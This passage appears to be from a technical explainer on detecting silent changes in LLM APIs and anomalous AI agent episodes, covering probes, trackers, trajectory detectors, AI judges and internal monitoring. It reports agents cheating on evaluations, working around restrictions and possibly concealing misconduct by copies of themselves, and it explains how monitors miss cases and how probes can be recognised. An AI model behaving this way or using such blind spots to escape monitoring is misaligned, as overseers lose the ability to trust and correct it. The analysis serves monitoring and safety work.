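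3. Split the pool into two groups of three in every possible way (there are 20), and compute the difference between the averages each time.
4. Count the splits whose difference is at least as large as the real one. Only the real split and its mirror image reach 4, so the p-value is 2/20, or 10%.

If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are arbitrary, so each of the 20 splits was equally likely to be the real one. Three answers from each period are too few, because the p-value can't fall below 10% however large the change is. With ten from each period there are 184,756 splits, so a computer normally tries a random sample.

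The test assumes that answers from an unchanged system are interchangeable. If all the old answers come from a quiet Sunday night and all the new ones from a busy Monday morning, server load alone could produce a small p-value. Spreading each set of requests over at least a full day reduces this risk.

### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the model only the letter "x" and have it return a single token. Some providers also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the most likely tokens. These add between 5 and 20 numbers to each reply, so it carries much more information than the token alone.

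The auditor sends the prompt N times in each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, it gets the lowest value in that list, because its true value can't be higher. The auditor then averages each token's log probability over each period and computes

S = (1/n) · Σ |old average_i − new average_i|

where n is the number of different tokens that appeared. The permutation test shuffles whole replies between the two periods and recomputes S each time.

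Chauvin and colleagues tested log probability tracking on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They trained some versions a little further, added random noise to the weights (the numbers that define a model) of others, or deleted a fraction of the weights. They compared the method with two others, using ten samples of each prompt per period. One compared the accuracy on each question in a benchmark of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, model equality testing, dates from 2025 and compares whole texts, in this case 50-token answers to 25 prompts. It counts the positions where two answers differ and checks whether answers from the same period resemble each other more than answers from different periods do.

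| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Small benchmark | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The AUC here is the chance that comparing the original model with an altered one gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. The intervals for log probability tracking and the small benchmark overlap considerably, so the evidence that tracking is more accurate overall is weak. The difference in cost is clear. Tracking was also far better at detecting deleted weights. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when only one weight in 1,024 was deleted, while the benchmark reached that level only when one in 16 was deleted, and model equality testing only when half were.

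The yearly costs are based on the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and one sample of each prompt per hour. At that rate, $0.14 a year pays for a test on ten new samples every ten hours. Collecting ten new samples every hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year.

Chauvin and colleagues then queried 189 endpoints (each one model offered by one provider) hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They followed the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years, which gives an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks' 14 endpoints averaged 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while OpenAI's 19 showed none in a combined 6.9 years.

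For this live monitoring, they replaced the p-value with a much stricter rule. They compared the latest 24 hourly replies with the 24 before them, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability had changed by a factor of about 2.7. The rule would therefore miss many of the slight alterations that the laboratory test could detect and, like any short rolling baseline, it would also miss a slow change. (Slow change is less of a worry here, since providers usually replace a model or its software in one step.)

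The changes are only suspected, because nobody confirmed them. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### Probes that need only text

Log probability tracking depends on the provider's cooperation. Chauvin and colleagues could reach 710 endpoints through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, but only 23% of the endpoints returned log probabilities. Providers can also block the cheapest queries by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter.

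Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get around this with a method called B3IT, which needs only the returned token. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable answer. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses. If token A's score inside the model exceeds token B's by d, and no other token is close, then at temperature T the model picks A with probability

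1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

At an exact tie, d is zero and the probability of A is 50% at any temperature. If a small update raises d to 0.01, the probability of A at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.25%, and it would take a huge number of samples to notice the change. At a temperature of 0.001, it becomes 99.995%, and a handful of samples is enough. For a prompt without a tie, a low temperature makes a small update harder to detect, because the model gives the same answer before and after it.

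Such prompts are easier to find than one might expect. The auditor sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that get more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one such prompt on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They attribute the ties to rounding and small variations in servers' arithmetic.

The auditor then samples each chosen prompt 50 times for the baseline, and later sends it again to see whether both answers still appear. If the two answers are still equally likely, three new samples will all give the same answer in a quarter of cases, so using one prompt alone would raise far too many false alarms. B3IT therefore averages over five prompts. In a laboratory test similar to the earlier one, it reached an AUC of about 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text reached 0.88 but cost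 $67.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes, counting only those that lasted at least four days. One matched a public record. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI began answering requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter one. That match is stronger confirmation than any of the 37 earlier detections had, but the other seven changes have no confirmed explanation.

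Another text-only method uses prompts that ask a model to choose from a short list, for example to pick a random number, letter or colour. Models pick some answers more often than others, and the favoured answers differ from one model to another. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build a test for customers of relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models. The customer sends five such prompts repeatedly, 250 requests in all, and compares the spread of answers on each prompt with that of a trusted source. The test combines the five p-values, giving the most influence to the smallest, so one prompt at 0.001 and four at 0.5 give about 0.005 overall. A test costs at most about five cents for the models priced in the paper. It detected most substitutions among 16 models, including some between models of the same family.

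### A detected change may not matter

These probes detect changes that no user would notice. In one of the 37 detections, on the provider Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change in the tokeniser, the software that converts between text and tokens. A move to different graphics chips can also trigger a detection. Chauvin and colleagues count any systematic difference as a change worth disclosing, because it can affect whether research is reproducible. That standard is reasonable for a researcher repeating an experiment, but too strict for the operator of the coding agent, who wants to know whether the agent fixes fewer bugs.

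Miao and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their test. For some models, even a minor change to configuration settings such as the system prompt made the test reject an endpoint that was still serving the right model. A rejection therefore doesn't show whether the model was substituted, a setting was changed or a tool was added.

A cheap probe is therefore best used to decide when to run a more expensive test. If the log probabilities jump on Tuesday, the operator can run a full set of coding tasks on Wednesday instead of waiting for the monthly run. The probe also helps to locate a fault, because a one-token request normally reaches the model without passing through the agent's harness, tools or memory. If the agent's success rate falls while the model's log probabilities stay level, the operator should check the harness first, as long as the probe and the agent use the same endpoint.

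### Fifty coding tasks a day

Marginlab, a company independent of the model developers, tests Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every day to see whether its work has got worse. It runs the agent on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of programming problems from real codebases, and publishes the share solved. According to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Marginlab always uses the latest release of Claude Code. The test therefore covers both the model and the harness as users experience them, so a fall in the score doesn't show which of the two changed.

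Fifty tasks give an imprecise result. If each run passes with probability p, independently of the others, the 95% margin for n runs is

±1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

With a pass rate of 58% and 50 runs, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports the tracker's thresholds for a significant change: 13.8 points for a day, 4.8 for a week of 350 runs and 2.3 for 1,400 runs. The margin-of-error formula gives 5.2 and 2.6 points for the two longer periods, so the tracker's lower thresholds trigger alarms slightly more easily.

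A threshold is also smaller than the change an operator can count on detecting. If the true pass rate falls by exactly the threshold, chance will put the measured fall below it about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₀ to p₁, the number of runs must be about

n = ( 1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁)) )² / (p₀ − p₁)²

For a fall from 58% to 54%, this comes to about 1,200 runs, or 24 days at 50 runs a day, if the operator knows the old rate exactly. If the operator estimates the old rate from an equally long period, the test needs about 2,400 runs in each period, or 48 days before the change and 48 after it.

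The formulas treat each run as a new task with the same chance of success. Marginlab repeats a fixed set of tasks, some much easier than others, so its daily scores vary less than the formulas imply. Suppose Claude Code always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves 12, and solves each of the other 18 half the time. The average is still 58%, but only the results on those 18 tasks vary from day to day. The daily margin shrinks from 14 points to about 8, and detecting a four-point fall takes about nine days instead of 24.

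To benefit from this, the operator has to compare each task's earlier results with its later ones. A permutation test can do so by shuffling the labels "before" and "after" within each task, so it never compares a hard task with an easy one. Measuring the difference in accuracy on each question, as Chauvin and colleagues did for their algebra benchmark, can also reveal a change that makes the agent better at some tasks and worse at others, even if its average accuracy stays the same.

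This gain in precision applies only to those 50 tasks. Suppose a fault halves the agent's chance of success on 8% of all programming tasks. A set of 50 will include four such tasks on average, but one set in 12 will include at most one, and the fault will barely affect the score on that set however many times Marginlab repeats the test. Repetition also can't remove variation that all of a day's runs share, such as server trouble. If the average moves more from day to day than variation between runs would explain, even the repeated test needs more than nine days.

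More tasks and more runs would help with both problems. Ofir Press, a co-creator of the original SWE-bench, recommended on the forum Hacker News running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five times a day would give 1,500 runs, enough to detect a four-point fall in a single day. But Marginlab's developer estimated that running 50 tasks a day through Anthropic's API would cost $100 to $150 a day, and used a $200-a-month subscription instead. At the same API price per task, Press's recommendation would cost $3,000 to $9,000 a day.

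Besides the pass rate, the tracker records tokens, running time and tool calls. An agent that needs twice as many tool calls to solve the same tasks has changed in a way users will notice, even though its pass rate is the same. These measures may also reveal a change sooner, since each run gives a number instead of just a pass or a fail.

### The alert of January 2026

At the end of January 2026, when the model was Claude Opus 4.5, the tracker reported a statistically significant fall over the past month, from a baseline of 58% to about 54%. The report drew hundreds of comments on Hacker News, many from people who had felt for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse. A member of the Claude Code team replied that the team had introduced a fault in the harness on 26 January and rolled it back on the 28th.

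The numbers don't fit the conclusion that the tracker had caught the fault. The fault was live for two or three days. To lower a 30-day average by four points, it would have had to cut the pass rate by 40 points on each of three days, or by 60 points on each of two. The pass rate started at 58%, so a 60-point cut was impossible.

The month may have been shorter than 30 days. One commenter noted that the published graph began on 8 January, which leaves 22 days up to the 29th. To explain the whole four-point drop over 22 days, the fault would have to cut the daily score by 29 points for three days, to about 29%, or by 44 points for two days, to about 14%. Commenters described scores that went up and down without a clear step, and one quoted a score of 50%. If the score was 50% on all three days, the fault explains only about one point of the drop.

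This test could hardly have detected a fault that short anyway. Three days give only 150 runs, so the pass rate would have to fall by about 11 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

So most of the fall, if it was real, had another cause. How likely it is to have been real depends on how the 58% baseline was measured. Against a known rate of 58%, a four-point fall over 1,100 independent runs has a p-value of about 0.007. If the 58% was an estimate from an equal number of runs, the p-value is about 0.06. If it came from a single day, it represents 29 of 50 tasks, and a four-point difference is no evidence of a real fall. The first two p-values may be too high because the tasks were the same each day. But the tracker tested for changes over a day, a week and a month, and testing repeatedly makes false alarms more common.

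The alert justified a closer look at Claude Code but was weak evidence for any claim about the cause. An earlier release of the harness, a change on Anthropic's servers or a baseline that happened to be too high could have produced the same graph. Log probabilities for the same model over the same weeks might have helped to distinguish these explanations, but they weren't available.

### What a repeated test misses

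Probes usually start from an empty session, but many faults appear only in long sessions, after the harness has compacted the context or the user has come back from a break. One of the faults behind Claude Code's decline in spring 2026 affected only stale sessions. Anthropic reports that it did not catch this fault through code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests or employees' own use of the product. The company then took over a week to find and confirm the cause. A set of probes should therefore include some that resume an old session and some long enough to force a compaction. These probes cost more to run, so they are repeated less often and their results have wider margins of error.

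Most probes also start without memories, so the coding agent could keep its full score on 50 standard tasks while a misleading note in its memory spoils its work for one user. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran probes with saved copies of their office agent's memories. An operator could do the same with the memories an agent keeps for real users, if those users gave permission, but the result would hold only for them.

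Repeated tests can also miss changes because companies often give different versions of a product to different users at the same time, to see which works better. A tracker that uses one account gets one version, and repeating the test 1,000 times gives no information about the others. This can mislead the company's own staff too. In the case of the stale sessions, an unrelated change to the display suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic didn't catch it even when testing the version that customers had.

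Faults that affect only some requests are hard to detect, even with a well-placed probe. The B3IT paper by Chauvin and colleagues recalls that in 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. If a similar fault hit 16% of the runs in a 50-task test and all of those runs failed, the expected pass rate would fall from 58% to 49%, which is still within the margin of error for a single day.

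Finally, a provider, a relay or the agent itself may recognise the probe. A single letter "x" arriving every hour is easy to spot, and a provider that wanted to hide a change could answer it with a stored reply. Miao and colleagues warn that a dishonest relay could send suspected probes to the model it advertises and everything else to a cheaper one. A developer may also, without intending to deceive, train a new model on data that includes the benchmark's tasks, which would raise the score without improving the agent's work for users. A capable agent may also notice that a task looks like a test and take more care over it than over a user's request.

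Private probes reduce these risks. The operator of the coding agent could take 50 real requests from past episodes, keep a copy of each codebase as it was at the time, and send the requests from ordinary accounts at varied times of day. Some requests will still become outdated or leak. Before replacing any, the operator should run the old and new requests side by side for a few weeks, so that a change in the test isn't mistaken for a change in the agent.

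## Finding unusual episodes

A repeated test can show that an agent has changed, but to find out which episodes went wrong, the operator has to search the episodes for anomalies. Statisticians distinguish point, contextual and collective anomalies, and a detector that finds one type can miss another.

A point anomaly is an episode that is unusual regardless of the task. For example, if no episode in the coding agent's baseline has more than 600 tool calls, the operator can tell that one with 4,000 is unusual without knowing what the user asked for.

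A contextual anomaly is behavior that is unusual only in its context. Deleting a directory is routine when the user has asked the agent to clear away old files, but alarming when the user has asked it to rename a function. A detector can find such anomalies only by comparing what the agent did with what the user requested.

A collective anomaly is a group of ordinary events that are unusual together. Unlike drift, it may last only one night. Suppose one account starts 60 episodes in a night, and in each the agent looks up ten customer records to answer a plausible question. No single episode would raise concern, but together they expose 600 records.

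The steps of one episode can also form a collective anomaly. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that leaks data through three ordinary steps: it reads a confidential file, writes a summary of it and emails the summary outside the company.

Checking steps one at a time works poorly on such episodes. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, built a collection in which some agents strayed from the user's task while using only legitimate tools. They tried nine measures of single steps, such as how uncertain a model was about the step, with three models. The best combination reached an AUC of only 0.73. They also had a model score each episode on whether the agent had kept to its role, pursued the user's goal and relied on evidence it really had. Those scores reached AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99 on the same episodes.

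All the detectors below check one episode or one action at a time, so none of them would flag the 60 lookups. To find those, the operator has to group episodes by account, and could then chart how many customer records each account reads per day.

### Unusual episodes and harmful ones

An unusual episode may be a good one. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) describes LivePlan, a rule-based monitor that checks coding agents for patterns such as submitting a fix without testing it. It also looks for long searches through the codebase, which can mean either that the agent is lost or that the bug spans several places the agent needs to read. LivePlan therefore only gives advice after a long search, but it blocks an untested submission. Agents solved 5 to 15 percentage points more benchmark problems with LivePlan, so the signals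 seem useful, but this doesn't show how often they are wrong.

Harmful conduct can also be common, which is a worse problem for a detector that looks for rare behaviour. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI, a UK government body that tests AI models, found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. If an operator used transcripts of such evaluations as a baseline, the detector would treat some cheating as normal.

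An operator who wants to find harm therefore has to define it, by labelling examples, writing rules or describing it to an AI judge. A detector that learns only from past normal episodes doesn't need that definition and may find faults nobody had thought of, but someone still has to decide whether each one matters.

### Detectors that learn normal behaviour

Three figures describe how well a detector works. The detection rate (also called recall) is the share of bad episodes it flags, the false-positive rate is the share of good episodes it flags, and precision is the share of flagged episodes that are bad.

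Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TRACEAEGIS*, describe a detector that builds templates from an agent's past tool calls. It needs a log of the calls, with their inputs, outputs and order, but not the agent's reasoning. One of their test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It normally runs two tools to interpret the symptoms and then calls one or more departments, in any order. The detector works in four steps:

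1. It sorts the tools into levels. The symptom tools come first, and the departments share a level because their order doesn't matter.
2. It cuts each past episode into units. If the agent sent a patient to orthopaedics and psychiatry, the detector stores one unit that leads from the symptoms to orthopaedics and another that leads to psychiatry.
3. A language model summarises the conditions for each unit, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
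4. For a new episode, the detector checks whether each unit has occurred before and whether its conditions hold. If either check fails, it raises an alarm.

The check on units can find an episode where the agent called a department before interpreting the symptoms. The check on conditions can find a contextual anomaly, such as an episode where the agent made a normal sequence of calls but sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

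Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested TraceAegis on this agent and on a purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal episodes for each. Using the model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis detected 96.3% of the hospital anomalies and 93.3% of the purchasing ones. The published precision and accuracy imply that the test used 300 normal episodes per agent, and that TraceAegis wrongly flagged 10 (3.3%) for the hospital agent and 21 (7%) for the purchasing agent. In a separate test at a technology company, it detected 132 of 140 planted anomalies in the order or content of an agent's steps, but the researchers didn't report a false-positive rate.

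Templates suit an agent with a fixed workflow. The coding agent might read, edit and test in a different order for every bug, so many of its good episodes would contain a unit the detector had never seen. TraceAegis also keeps every relation between tools that it learns, so if a bad episode gets into the record, its pattern stays permitted.

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, replaces templates with a neural network that practises reconstructing normal plans. The network reads the embeddings of a plan's steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the steps from those numbers. Because it has practised only on normal plans, it should rebuild a strange one badly. Another part of the network turns the user's task into 128 numbers, and training moves each task close to its own plan and away from other tasks' plans. Training minimises

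L = L_match + 0.5 · L_rebuild

where L_match is large if tasks lie far from their own plans, and L_rebuild is large if the rebuilt steps are wrong. The matching part is for plans that belong to some other task, and the rebuilding part is for plans that make no sense. Advani scores the results by F1, which combines precision and detection rate and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Matching alone reached 0.82, rebuilding alone 0.75 and both together 0.92. Methods that averaged the embeddings of all the steps reached at most 0.69, because one odd step gets lost in an average.

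Advani trained Trajectory Guard on 5,752 normal plans but used corrupted plans to set the alarm threshold. In a test on 1,000 normal plans and 836 corrupted ones, it caught 91% of the corrupted plans, and 94% of the plans it flagged were corrupted, which implies that it flagged about 5% of the normal plans. Its F1 score was 0.96 on plans of two to five steps but 0.87 on plans of more than ten. Advani attributes this to the network representing each plan with 128 numbers, which is too few for a long plan, so it reconstructs even valid long plans badly. An operator would therefore get false alarms about some episodes just because they were long.

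### Detectors that learn faults or risks

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to read an episode and identify the first wrong step, so that the agent can go back to the point before it. Training required labelled faults, so they took 31,742 expert episodes, introduced a fault into each and had a language model write what happened next. A third of the faults made the task fail, a third wasted effort, and a third had the agent carry on when the task was impossible or already finished.

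The trained model detected 82.5% of the faulty episodes with a precision of 82.9%. Since half of the episodes were normal, its false-positive rate was probably around 17%. The same model without the training detected 69% of the faulty episodes. Training improved fault location more, raising the score from 6% to 54%.

TrajAD defines wasted effort as any episode where a shorter one would have had the same result. By that standard, most real episodes may be anomalies. The normal episodes in the test were expert demonstrations that another model had checked for sound reasoning. On the coding agent's ordinary work, TrajAD would probably raise many more alarms about harmless detours than it did in the test.

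Dhodapkar and Pishori's SafetyDrift is meant to warn of harm before it happens. It tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve fixed rules turn these into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. An agent that has read sensitive data and then does something irreversible over the network, such as sending an email, reaches "violated" and stays there.

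SafetyDrift treats the levels as a Markov chain, meaning that the chance of moving to another level depends only on the current one. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these chances from 285 episodes. Over all kinds of task, an agent at the mild level has a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of moving to elevated and a 13% chance of a violation. From elevated, the chance of a violation at the next step is 7%. Starting from mild, the chance of a violation within two steps is therefore

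0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 ≈ 0.24

Within five steps it is about 46%. SafetyDrift does this calculation separately for each kind of task and raises an alarm when the result exceeds a threshold.

On 72 test episodes, SafetyDrift detected 36 of 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and wrongly flagged 4 of 34 safe episodes (11.8%). Because there were so few safe episodes, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate is wide, from 5% to 27%.

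An operator could get almost the same scores as SafetyDrift from the type of task alone, without observing the agent. In the full data, all 100 communication tasks and 80 of the 100 data-handling tasks ended in a violation, compared with six of the 157 system administration and debugging tasks. Flagging every communication and data-handling task would detect 180 of the 186 violations and flag 20 of the 171 safe episodes. In a test set with the same proportions, this rule would flag about 37 of 38 violations and 4 of 34 safe episodes, which is slightly better than SafetyDrift's result. The test therefore gives no evidence that tracking the agent's risk level predicts violations better than knowing the type of task.

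The labels are also circular, because the rules that set the risk level also define the violation that SafetyDrift predicts. These rules don't depend on what an email contains, so an agent that carefully removed private details before sending a summary would still count as a violator. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks.

### AI judges

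An AI judge takes the least work to set up, because the operator only has to describe what counts as wrong and give a language model the log. The papers above compare their own detectors with such judges. On the corrupted plans, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a slightly higher F1 than Trajectory Guard (0.95 against 0.92), but took about 0.6 seconds per plan instead of 0.03. On the SafetyDrift episodes, Claude Haiku, judging one step at a time, detected 53% of the violations and flagged 38% of the safe episodes. When it also saw the three most recent actions, it detected 58% of the violations and flagged 47% of the safe episodes.

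These comparisons don't show what a good judge can do now. The models were small or are out of date, and Haiku was scored against labels that weren't based on the content of the emails.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives results from real work. In auto mode, a judge decides whether Claude Code may carry out an action, so the user doesn't have to approve it. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a wrong decision, or the tool results, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker.

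The judge works in two stages. The first stage gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is biased towards blocking. If it blocks the action, the second stage reviews the same material and reasons before deciding.

| | Harmless real actions blocked (of 10,000) | Dangerous real actions missed (of 52) | Dangerous synthetic actions missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
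| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With only 52 real cases, the 95% interval around the 17% runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, it treated a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

The rates in the table are per action, and an episode contains many actions. If the judge checks 50 harmless actions in an episode and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

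1 − 0.996⁵⁰ ≈ 18%

Auto mode can tolerate this because a blocked agent usually finds another way to do the task. An operator who sends every alarm to a person would find it much harder to tolerate.

### What artificial anomalies do to the scores

Apart from Anthropic's 52 cases, people or models deliberately created nearly all the anomalies in these tests. Researchers do this because real faults are rare and hard to label, but it probably makes the scores too high. Anthropic's judge missed synthetic dangerous actions a third as often as real ones, even though many of the synthetic attempts were deliberately disguised.

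For Trajectory Guard, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three unsuitable steps into each normal plan. In a plan for a telephone customer, for example, GPT-5 added a step to search for new apps. Advani acknowledges that this risks circularity, since the test measures how well a detector finds steps that a language model classifies as unsuitable. The inserted steps also make each plan longer, and a detector can use the extra length as a clue that real faults may not provide.

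Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections of failed or attacked episodes, and it detected 86% of one and 92% of the other. Neither collection contains normal episodes, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100% on both. These figures mean little without a false-positive rate from the same source.

How researchers split their data can inflate a detector's score. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, used 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. With a random split into training and test sets, a detector that used only the tool names and a few numbers about each call reached an AUC of 0.90. When the test set contained only tasks that were absent from training, its AUC fell to 0.64, because it had mostly learned which tools go with which task. The AUC of a version that also used the content of the calls fell from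 0.99 to 0.89.

Even with that division, a detector may partly be picking up one model's style, because all the attacks in Zavrak's main dataset targeted one model, while the normal sessions came from eight. On a different dataset with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, Zavrak's simplest detectors found only 60% to 65% of the bad sessions and flagged 21% to 31% of the good ones.

TrajAD did better on unfamiliar tasks. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues left one field out of training, the detector's F1 on that field was 0.83, compared with 0.84 when they included it. But the same procedure generated the faults in the training and test episodes, so this doesn't show that TrajAD would detect a fault that arose naturally. People who checked 500 of the episodes agreed with 96% of the fault labels, which shows that the labels are accurate but not that the faults are realistic.

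### When bad episodes are rare

Most of these tests contain at least as many bad episodes as good ones. In real use, serious faults are probably much rarer, and then most alarms are false. If π is the share of episodes that are bad, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

d·π / ( d·π + f·(1 − π) )

Suppose one episode in 10,000 is bad and the detector has SafetyDrift's published rates. Among 10,000 episodes, it would raise an average of 0.947 real alarms and about 1,180 false ones (9,999 × 0.118), so about one alarm in 1,250 would be real. For the coding agent, that means 118 alarms a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take nearly 20 hours a day and find one bad episode every ten or eleven days.

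The same calculation for the other detectors gives:

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real alarms if 1 in 10,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, hospital agent | 96.3% | 3.3% | 1 in 350 |
| Trajectory Guard | 91% | about 5% | 1 in 500 |
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% | 1 in 1,250 |
| TrajAD | 82.5% | about 17% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Auto mode, both stages (per action) | 83% | 0.4% | 1 in 50 |

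Only auto mode's false-positive rate comes from real traffic. The others could turn out higher or lower on an operator's own episodes.

For half the alarms to be real, false alarms have to be as rare as real ones. With SafetyDrift's detection rate, this requires

f = d·π / (1 − π) ≈ 0.0095%

or about one false alarm per 10,600 good episodes. That is about 1,250 times lower than the published rate. Improving the detection rate would hardly help, since even a perfect one would only change one real alarm in 1,250 to one in 1,180. To be 95% confident of a rate this low, an operator would need about 32,000 good episodes without a single false alarm, and SafetyDrift's test had 34.

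A detector that scores higher on a balanced test may therefore be the worse choice in practice. On the hospital episodes, TraceAegis with the model GPT-OSS-120B had an F1 of 0.95, while the same model used alone as a judge had 0.87. TraceAegis detected more anomalies (97% against 78%), but by the same calculation as before, it flagged 23 of the 300 normal episodes and the judge flagged only six. If one episode in 10,000 were anomalous, about one in 790 of TraceAegis's alarms would be real, compared with one in 260 of the judge's.

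When misconduct is common, a much larger share of alarms are real. If one episode in ten is bad, SafetyDrift's rates would make 47% of the alarms real. A detector that is useful for finding frequent cheating could therefore be useless for finding rare sabotage.

A second review stage can be slow and careful because it only examines what the first stage has flagged. In Anthropic's figures, the second stage removes 95% of the false alarms. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, about one alarm in 900 is real after the first stage and one in 50 after both. But a second stage can only cancel alarms, and it cancels some real ones too, which lowers the detection rate from 93% to 83% in these figures.

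If a third stage worked as well as the second, more than a quarter of the remaining alarms would be real. It probably wouldn't, because the false alarms that reach it are ones the judge has already misclassified twice, and a similar model is likely to make the same mistakes.

People become less reliable reviewers at the last stage as they see more harmless cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code and were asked to approve its actions. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

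The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for its own product. A reviewer who knows that a detector has flagged each case may also be more attentive than the testers were. Still, when only one alarm in 50 is real, the reviewer mostly sees harmless cases, much as the testers did. An operator can measure how often reviewers miss dangerous cases by adding some known ones to their queue.

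### Counting what the monitor missed

OpenAI uses AI judges to monitor its staff's coding agents. As of March 2026, the main judge was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most capable models. It checked 99.9% of internal coding traffic, including the agents' reasoning, and people reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes. OpenAI found agents that were too ready to work around restrictions to finish a task, but no real cases of sabotage or scheming.

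Nobody knows the judge's detection rate for such cases, so it is unclear how reassuring this is. If the judge detects 89% of them, it has about a 1% chance of missing both of two cases. If it detects 20%, it has about a 5% chance of missing all of 13 cases. When the judge does find cases, dividing the count by the detection rate estimates the true number. With 200 confirmed cases, the true number is about 240 if the judge detects 83%, and 2,000 if it detects 10%.

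OpenAI's only evidence about the detection rate is that its monitoring flagged everything employees had reported on their own, as well as cases they hadn't reported. This is encouraging for conduct that people notice. If employees had made 20 reports (an invented number), the 95% upper bound on the miss rate for such cases would be 14%. But the comparison can't reveal conduct that both the employees and the judge overlooked.

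The 0.1% of episodes that the judge doesn't read could matter disproportionately. That is 10,000 in every ten million, and OpenAI says they come mainly from custom or local setups, so they aren't a random sample. A model might also overlook, or even conceal, misconduct by copies of itself. OpenAI has other models, including older ones, check the same episodes, which reduces this risk as long as they don't share the newest model's blind spots.

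Checking every flagged case doesn't find the cases that a detector missed. NIST searched transcripts of agents' tests for cheating and had people validate every case it reported as successful cheating, but it warns that its figures include only what its tool detected.

Comparing only flagged episodes has a similar weakness. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged in May and June 2026. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. If the pipeline flags harmless sessions more readily in one mode than in the other, the comparison for all sessions could look quite different.

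Estimating the number of missed cases directly requires reading episodes that the detector didn't flag. If one episode in 10,000 is bad and the detector finds 90% of them, about one unflagged episode in 100,000 is bad. A reviewer would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen unflagged episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing a single missed case. The operator can reduce this work by sampling more heavily from episodes that were close to being flagged and giving each of them less weight in the estimate, but this only helps if the missed cases tend to be among them. Planting known cases takes much less work, but it probably underestimates the miss rate, because planted cases tend to be easier to detect than real ones.

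## Following one agent and one user: how change is measured

To find out whether an agent has slowly begun to serve one user worse, or whether that user has stopped checking its work, the operator has to link all the episodes between the two and compare later ones with earlier ones. A detector that checks episodes one at a time can't show such changes.

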